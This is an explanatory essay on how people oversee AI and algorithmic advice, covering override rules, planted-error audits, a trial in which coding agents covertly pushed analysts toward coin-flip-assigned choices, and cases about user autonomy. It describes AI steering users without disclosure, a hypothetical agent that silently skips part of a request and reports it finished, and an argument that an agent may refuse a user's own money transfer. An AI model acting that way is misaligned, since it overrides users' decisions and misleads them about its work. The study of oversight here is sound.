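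The AI's mistakes also affected later decisions that people made without it. After the researchers switched the AI off in the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning misclassified 24 percent of this kind of image, significantly more than the 6 percent for people who had never used it. People who had received the warning misclassified 15 percent, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other rates. So the warning may have partly protected people from learning the AI's bias, but the evidence for that is weak.

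The unwarned students in the first experiment estimated that the AI was wrong 22 percent of the time, close to the true figure of 17 percent, but still followed much of its wrong advice. More than 80 percent of the people who used the AI in the third experiment said they had noticed errors. People can learn from a warning how often a system is wrong, but not which recommendations to doubt. Giving a warning takes little effort, and in the first experiment it didn't make people less accurate where the AI was right, but an office can't rely on it to make oversight effective.

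A system could also show how uncertain a particular prediction is, for example by replacing a score of 7 with a range from 5 to 8. This could discourage people from treating a score as a fact about the applicant. Bhatt and Sargeant would often withhold uncertain predictions because they think showing them would probably make people's decisions worse. A wide range also lets a reviewer pick whichever end fits what she already believes.

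Lee and colleagues examined one source of this uncertainty in a field experiment at a selective American university. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the same kinds of information, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw for each applicant.

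When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The researchers conclude that arbitrary differences between models had little effect on the officers' decisions. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.1 points, and only about 4 percent of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score. An increase of 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect that applicants would care about.

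The admissions officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university didn't admit or reject anyone on the score alone. A bail judge with a risk label and a few minutes on the phone might be much easier to sway. The officers never saw that the models disagreed, so the experiment can't show what people do when a system displays its uncertainty.

### What an override costs the person

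An office can make overrides harder by requiring a written reason or a supervisor's approval. This can improve decisions if it discourages weak overrides more than strong ones. Suppose officers would make 100 overrides if neither were required. In 40 cases they have good evidence and are right 80 percent of the time, and in 60 they have only a hunch and are right 30 percent of the time. They would be right in 32 of the first group and 18 of the second, or 50 in total, so their overrides would add as many errors as they remove. If having to fill in a short form stops them from overriding on a hunch, they make only the other 40 overrides and get 32 right and 8 wrong, a net reduction of 24 errors.

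A longer form might instead take so much time that officers drop half of their overrides, regardless of the evidence. They would then make 50 and get about 25 right. The office would gain nothing, and officers would lose the chance to help some of the people they were sure about. Because the officer does the extra work and the claimant gets the benefit, even a well-founded override may not seem worth the trouble on a busy day. A fixed limit on overrides avoids the paperwork, but officers can reach it before an urgent case arrives.

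Making overrides hard can also move discretion somewhere else. Research by Brayne and Christin in a large police department and a criminal court, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that algorithmic tools tended to shift discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of the work. An officer who can't easily override a checklist may, for example, decide that a doubtful address is "verified", which would lower the score. The office's records would then show perfect agreement with the system but contain false data.

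To avoid rewarding automatic approval, the office could also require a reason for a random sample of approvals. If overriding a case adds 15 minutes of work, writing up one approval in every 20 in the same detail adds an average of 45 seconds to each approval. That is 50% more time for a reviewer who spends 90 seconds on a case, so the office would have to give her fewer cases. It would have to count her reviewing time as productive too, since a manager who still ranked staff by cases closed would undo much of the change.

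### How the office checks the result

These designs need testing where they are used. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people could tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Attempts to improve this ability helped in seven studies, hurt in five, and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so their results may not apply to experienced staff.

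Random checks are one way to test a system already in use. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price that experts audit random samples of a medical AI's work over time. This would show how often the system is wrong, but it could take a long time to show whether reviewers catch its mistakes, because a small sample may contain only a few. Neely proposes adding known errors to the cases reviewers see and measuring how many they catch.

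Suppose a benefits office gives a reviewer 1,000 old cases whose correct outcomes it has already established. It plants wrong recommendations in 50 of them and leaves correct ones in the other 950. She catches 20 of the 50, so her catch rate is 40 percent. If each planted error is an independent test of her reviewing, the standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

and the 95 percent margin of error is about twice that, or 14 percentage points. Her true catch rate is probably between 26 and 54 percent. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the office would have to plant about 370 errors.

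Suppose she also overrides 10 of the correct recommendations. Her 30 overrides, 3 percent of all cases, reduce the number of errors from 50 to 40. The override rate alone wouldn't distinguish her from a colleague with the same rate who catches only two of the planted errors and overrides 28 correct recommendations, which would raise the number of errors to 76.

The catch rate can be misleading too. Someone who rejected 40 percent of all recommendations at random would also catch about 20 of the 50 errors, but would reject about 380 correct ones. The office therefore has to look at both the errors people catch and the correct recommendations they reject.

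An audit of this kind takes up reviewers' time. The office can plant only the kinds of errors it knows about, so a reviewer might pass the test and still miss a new kind. Reviewers who know that a test is under way may be more careful than usual, but a secret test requires the office to mix the planted errors in with current cases and make sure that none of them reaches a real family. Reviewers may also resent a secret test, especially if managers use it to punish them. The office would learn more by using the audit to find out whether 200 cases a day is too many, for instance by repeating it at 50 a day.

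### Results that change with repeated use

A single audit can also go out of date, because people's behavior changes as they use a system. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people without information about the AI's accuracy made more errors on the second five images with wrong AI advice than on the first five. The same happened in both groups that used the AI in the third experiment. People can also come to rely on a system less, as judges did with risk scores in a study of sentencing in Virginia that Lee and colleagues cite.

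Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects at any given point. Suppose that at a reviewer's 200th case, her accuracy would be

- 80 percent if she had never had the system,
- 88 percent if she were getting it for the first time,
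- 84 percent if she had used it from the start, and
- 77 percent if she had used it until then and had just lost it.

The *immediate effect* is a gain of 8 points, from 80 to 88. The *habituation effect* is a loss of 4 points, from 88 to 84, perhaps because she has stopped checking. The *global effect* is the sum of the two, a gain of 4 points over never having the system. The *skilling effect* is a loss of 3 points, the difference between her accuracy after losing the system and what it would have been if she had never used it. A short trial would mostly measure the immediate effect and might lead the office to expect twice the benefit it will eventually get.

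Some trials switch the system on and off at random from case to case. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the results, because having the system in one case may change how a person decides the next case without it. They recommend that some people always have the system, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. This design separates the four effects but gives less precise estimates for a given number of people. A small office might have too few reviewers for such a trial, but it could still repeat its planted-error audit every few months.

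### How much accuracy to give up

Better design can reduce the errors that slack causes, but it can't determine how many errors are acceptable. Suppose an office tests three rules on 10,000 benefit claims. If it bans overrides, 500 decisions are wrong. If it allows overrides that officers can support with evidence, 440 are wrong. If it also allows overrides without evidence, 520 are wrong. The office has good reason to choose the second rule over the first, because the second gives officers more discretion and produces fewer errors. The third rule gives officers slack but produces 80 more errors than the second.

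The office might reduce the 80 errors to 30 by having officers record their own view first or by giving them fewer cases. It would still have to decide whether the officers' remaining discretion is worth 30 errors. The office may hope that officers will help families whose distress they can't document, but some of the errors will take money from families who are entitled to it. People will also disagree about what counts as an error. If an officer forgives a missed deadline out of pity, the office may count a mistake where others see justified mercy.

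The answer can reasonably differ between kinds of decisions. A hospital has little reason to accept extra errors from a dosing calculator so that doctors can act on hunches, since the patient bears the harm and probably shares the aim of getting the dose right. A library could let its staff waive fines without giving a reason, because a bad decision costs a few dollars. Bail is harder, because an error may keep someone in jail or expose somebody else to a crime. Kentucky's legislature has already set the level of risk at which it stops recommending release. It could also state publicly how many extra errors it would tolerate so that judges can depart from those recommendations without having to prove they are right.

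## What AI assistants should leave to their users

People who consult an AI assistant often don't know what they have to decide, whereas a bail judge who is given a risk label does. If a tenant asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who kept her deposit, it may suggest writing a letter or going to court, and she may never think of an option it left out. Unlike a risk score, the chatbot also gives reasons, answers her objections, and adjusts its advice to what she has told it about herself.

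Some AI assistants, called *agents*, use software tools to carry out tasks. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent whether a price increase raised her profits. The agent has to choose which months to compare and whether to subtract refunds, and either choice could change the answer. She had the authority to make both choices, but she sees only the final figure, so she doesn't know about them and can't override them.

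### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic ran a randomized trial to test how far an agent can influence such choices. They published it as *How AI Agents Shape Experts' Judgment Calls* on October 27, 2026. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts experienced in working out causes from data used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate a fictional advice program for farms and recommend whether a cooperative should expand it.

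Each analyst had to make four choices, each between two reasonable options. One choice, as The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes it, was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. The others were which farms to compare, whether the result should cover every farm or only those in the program, and how to weight the data. For each choice, a coin flip secretly decided which option the AI agent would favor. The agent had to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to drop it if the evidence favored the other.

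Analysts picked the favored option 86 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the agents had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice, from 81 percent for the farms covered to 92 percent for the measure of productivity.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose analysts adopt whatever the agent favors in a share *f* of decisions and ignore the agent in the rest. They then agree with it in *f* + (1 − *f*)/2 of all decisions. An agreement rate of 0.86 implies *f* = 0.72, so the coin would have determined nearly three-quarters of the choices.

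Some analysts stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6 percent of the time when it agreed. If the agent disagreed with half of them, they sided with it in 77 percent of cases, the average of 60 and 94. Analysts overall sided with the agent in 86 percent of cases, so those who hadn't stated a preference must have sided with it even more often.

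Both options were reasonable, so analysts who chose the agent's option made no error, and their choice doesn't count as automation bias. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that following a sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. The analysts may have weighed the reasons they heard quite well, but a coin toss determined which option the agent argued for. If the coin had landed the other way, the same analyst would often have heard a sound argument for the other option and chosen that instead.

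Many also lost track of where their reasons came from. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent used at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent said they had got it from the AI. Fifty-two percent thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's, though the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced everyone else. An employer therefore can't find out how much its analysts depend on an agent just by asking them.

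The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favored expanding the program, 54 percent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it didn't. With groups of about 25, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 27 percentage points either way. TecnoAndroid reports that an unadjusted one-sided test of the effect gave p = 0.037, but that the main analysis, which allowed for differences between the analysts, gave p = 0.069. When making their recommendations, the analysts could compare their numbers with the cooperative's threshold, a 3 to 4 percent improvement in productivity, but their earlier choices could have changed those numbers.

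Eleven more analysts worked without an agent. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. The median time was 90 minutes for the 11 and 65 for the 50. Because the 11 chose to work without an agent and had less experience on average, the trial can't show that the agent prevented errors or saved time.

The trial used a single task, and Anthropic deliberately gave the agents stronger leanings than they might have in ordinary work. Anthropic also designed the task, built the agent and analyzed the answers. The main finding doesn't reflect well on Claude, but a trial by an independent team using another company's agent would provide better evidence than a second trial by Anthropic.

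### Advice that repeats what the user knows

An assistant can also make people more confident in a belief without giving them new evidence. Someone who reads a claim in a news article might ask a chatbot whether it is true and get an answer based on the same article. Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers who modeled this effect, calls it an echo chamber in Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026). *Correlation neglect* means treating overlapping evidence as independent, as the radiologists did with an AI's predictions.

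Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a person who answers a yes-or-no question with an AI's help. Each has several pieces of evidence, and the *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person's evidence adds up to a number, ℓ_H, which is positive if it favors "yes" and negative if it favors "no". The AI's evidence adds up to ℓ_A in the same way. Someone who ignores the overlap answers "yes" if

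ℓ_H + β × ℓ_A

is greater than zero. Here β is the person's trust in the AI, and a β of 1 gives the AI's evidence full weight.

Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly and gave the AI the right weight would never do worse with its help. Someone who ignores the overlap does worse than they would alone if the AI's capability, meaning how informative its evidence is, falls below

(β + 2λ − 2) / β

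times their own. With an overlap of 0.9 and full trust, this is 0.8. If they trust the AI half as much, it drops to 0.6, because they give less weight to the evidence they count twice. There is also an upper limit. With the same overlap and full trust, once the AI is more than about 1.07 times as capable as the person, it does better alone than the two do together. Only an AI between those two limits produces complementarity.

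However, the predicted harm in this example is small. A person who is right 76 percent of the time working alone would be right about 75 percent of the time with the most harmful AI at that level of overlap.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to an existing experiment, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered first and then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. In 2,199 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent. Yet workers gave the AI's evidence only 28.5 percent of the ideal weight calculated from the model, so their main problem was trusting it too little.

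The data are less informative about correlation neglect. They rule out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely, but there was too little overlap to show how well they allowed for it. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was about 0.20 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

GPT-4o alone was right 88.4 percent of the time, compared with 85.1 percent for workers who used it. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they chose its answer 70 percent of the time. In a simulation, a rule that weighed each worker's confidence against the AI's record on the question chose the AI's answer 92 percent of the time and reached 87.7 percent accuracy. A similar rule for Llama did 1.4 points worse than the real workers, who could read Llama's answers and notice bad reasoning.

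The workers gave way to GPT-4o in 70 percent of disagreements, not much more often than the analysts gave way to an agent whose preference was set by a coin flip. The people and tasks differed too much to compare the rates closely, but the workers would have done better by giving way more often, while the analysts had no reason to change their minds except the agent's arguments. Telling everyone to trust AI more, or less, would therefore be bad advice for some of them.

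### Supervising agents all day

A programmer who uses autocomplete can read each suggestion before accepting it. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, contrasts this with a future in which many agents work on the same code and people struggle to keep track of them.

Some Anthropic employees are already close to being unable to review everything their agents produce. Inc. Russia reports that, in the company's study of its staff, agents' total working hours first exceeded people's in March 2026 and were six times as long by August. By the study's estimate, even an employee in a non-technical job would need half the working day to read all of their agents' output. Few workplaces use agents this heavily, but full review quickly becomes impossible as use grows.

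Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the mental abilities that reliable oversight requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They think current ways of building and using agents contribute to this. They want developers to treat the needs of the people who oversee agents as at least as important as what the agents can do.

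Their remedies are design features that help people judge the agent's work critically and organizational procedures that counteract the loss of skill. In the farm analysts' case, the agent might list the choices it made, with the alternatives, and the organization might have analysts do every tenth evaluation without the agent.

This is a position paper, and the evidence on deskilling is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies showed. The argument also applies to some users more than others. A shopkeeper who never learned statistics has no statistical skill to lose, and an agent may let her answer questions she would otherwise have to guess at.

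Asking people to approve more steps probably won't help. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention when a task produces dozens of approval requests. Claude Code therefore has a Plan Mode, in which the agent shows its whole plan at the start and the user can edit it before anything happens. Reviewing the plan once with care may well be better than approving forty steps carelessly. But if the plan includes "measure harvest per hectare" and no alternative, the user may approve it without realizing there was a choice.

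### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude considers wrong, Claude can object but should still try to fix it the user's way. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, similarly says that if a conversation seems to be going against the user's long-term goals, the assistant should briefly mention this and then respect the user's decision.

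The constitution gives the model more responsibility for the user's welfare than the Model Spec does. It asks Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing and to accept the kinds of reliance they would endorse on reflection. When somebody wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favor autonomy. The Model Spec places more weight on the assistant having no agenda of its own, and treats selective emphasis as a form of steering. The constitution's approach may help a user who has overlooked something important, but it is riskier when the model misjudges what is good for her.

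Both documents give reasons to object to what the agents in the analysts trial did. The agents emphasized one option because of a coin flip and didn't disclose it, and under the constitution, influence that a model would be reluctant to disclose is a warning sign. An ordinary model might also favor harvest per hectare, because most studies in its training data used that measure. A ban on hidden agendas does little about a preference that nobody knows the model has. Herdağdelen and colleagues worry that such preferences, which nobody chose, could influence policy and research. If many research teams used the same model, they might all favor the same options.

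It is also uncertain how well a written rule can change an assistant's manner. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent that was supposed to help people reflect on decisions. The agent changed its behavior in response to rules that are easy to check from the output, such as a limit on reply length. But it challenged participants in only about 1 percent of its turns, both in a study where its instructions asked it to and in one where they didn't mention challenge. Developers also train their models on such norms, which may work better than instructions alone.

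### How assistants behave

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating users' values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning, and keep social boundaries. It uses language models to write the users' messages and grade the replies. The assistants showed low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulating users' values. More capable models didn't consistently do better.

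A single total score can hide a serious weakness. The score also depends on a view of what agency requires. A user in a hurry may not feel that an assistant supports her agency by asking questions or teaching her to do the task herself. Newer models have since replaced those in the test, so the ranking may be out of date.

Real conversations are harder to grade because researchers can't see what users do next. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation might distort someone's picture of reality, give them value judgments that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. In some severe cases, Claude wrote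 entire personal messages that users seem to have sent unchanged.

Users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so a developer who trained a model to maximize ratings could make the problem worse. Even a rate of one in a thousand would mean 1,000 conversations a day for a service that handled a million. But the study measured only the potential for harm, and some people who sent a message written by Claude may have said what they wanted to say. As with the analysts trial, Anthropic was studying its own product.

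### An odd but harmless choice

A man asks an agent to rewrite his grandmother's recipes with every ingredient measured in teaspoons, including the potatoes. The agent could ask once whether he means the potatoes too, in case he made a mistake. If he says yes, it should go ahead under both companies' norms. He doesn't have to show that teaspoons are better, because the recipes are his and nobody else has to cook from them.

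An agent could take over a user's choice without refusing the request. Asked to convert the measurements in a recipe, it might convert the flour and sugar, leave the potatoes in pounds because it considers that more sensible, and report that it has finished. The user may not notice until he starts cooking, whereas a judge whose bail orders were rewritten by a system would at least have a changed order to object to. If the agent thinks part of a request is a bad idea, it should tell the user before leaving that part out.

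### A costly mistake

A woman asks an agent to take $40,000 out of her retirement account to pay off a loan that costs her $1,600 a year in interest. She thinks the withdrawal is tax-free, but it will cost her $12,000 in taxes and penalties. If the agent makes the transfer without telling her, it lets her make a mistake that one sentence might have prevented. Mill, who defended people's freedom to choose badly, thought it right to stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If falling is only a risk, Mill would warn him and let him decide.

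The agent has time to warn her. It should give her the $12,000 figure before it does anything, since a general remark that withdrawals can have tax consequences would be easy to ignore. If she still wants to go ahead, perhaps because she can't sleep while she owes money, the agent can fill in the form and leave her to submit it.

A critic might prefer the agent to refuse. Suppose 100 people make this request, of whom 80 are making a mistake and 20 have a good reason, such as an exemption from the penalty. Refusing them all would prevent 80 mistakes but block 20 sound plans. If the agent warned them instead and 60% of each group gave way, the same rate as the analysts, 32 people would still make the mistake and 12 would give up a sound plan. That makes 44 bad results, compared with 20 if the agent refuses and 80 if it says nothing. If the 20 could explain their reasons and the agent then dropped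 its objection, the total after a warning would fall to 32.

If only results count, an AI agent can be right to refuse when a woman asks it to transfer her money. The case for leaving the decision to her is that the money is hers and the company behind the agent has no authority over it, even if its software is better at tax law. This argument is weaker if the money also belongs to her husband, or if she seems to be following a swindler's instructions. The agent then has more reason to insist on a delay or decline to make the transfer.

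### No opinion yet

An assistant can state a concern and then respect the user's decision, but this doesn't protect her much if she asked for help without an opinion, because she can't disagree with the answer. *HumanAgencyBench* rewards assistants for asking clarifying questions, which might help her form an opinion, but she may not know enough to answer them.

People who can consult an AI may stop noticing when they don't know something. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes a preprint in which people answered questions about small visual details in films and could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36 percent of the questions without AI and 6 percent when they could consult one. Across the experiments, they were right 27.5 percent of the time without AI and 9.2 percent with it. The researchers had picked questions that the AI nearly always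 got wrong, so the drop doesn't show how AI affects accuracy in ordinary use. But people with AI were also more confident, and paying them for correct answers and penalizing wrong ones only partly reduced the effect.

For the farm evaluation, an agent could first check whether the choices affect its recommendation. Four choices between two options give 16 combinations, and the agent could calculate the result for each. If the program beat the cooperative's threshold in all 16, the analyst could safely leave the choices to the agent. If it did so in nine, the recommendation would depend on the choices, and the analyst should see the best argument for each option before the agent recommends one. This would take much less of her attention than approving every step. But the agent would still decide which options to include, and an analyst with no view of her own might not notice a missing one.

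Personal decisions have no set threshold for choosing one option over another. If a woman asks whether to leave her job and says she has no idea, an assistant that immediately answers "yes" may make the decision for her. Answering "only you can decide" doesn't help her, especially if she has nobody else to ask. The assistant could ask what she would miss about the job, set out the arguments for staying and for leaving, and then, if she wants its view, give it and explain what would change it. She may still follow that view, but she will have had a chance to disagree. Someone who asks which of two phone chargers to buy probably just wants an answer, and asking about her values first would waste her time.
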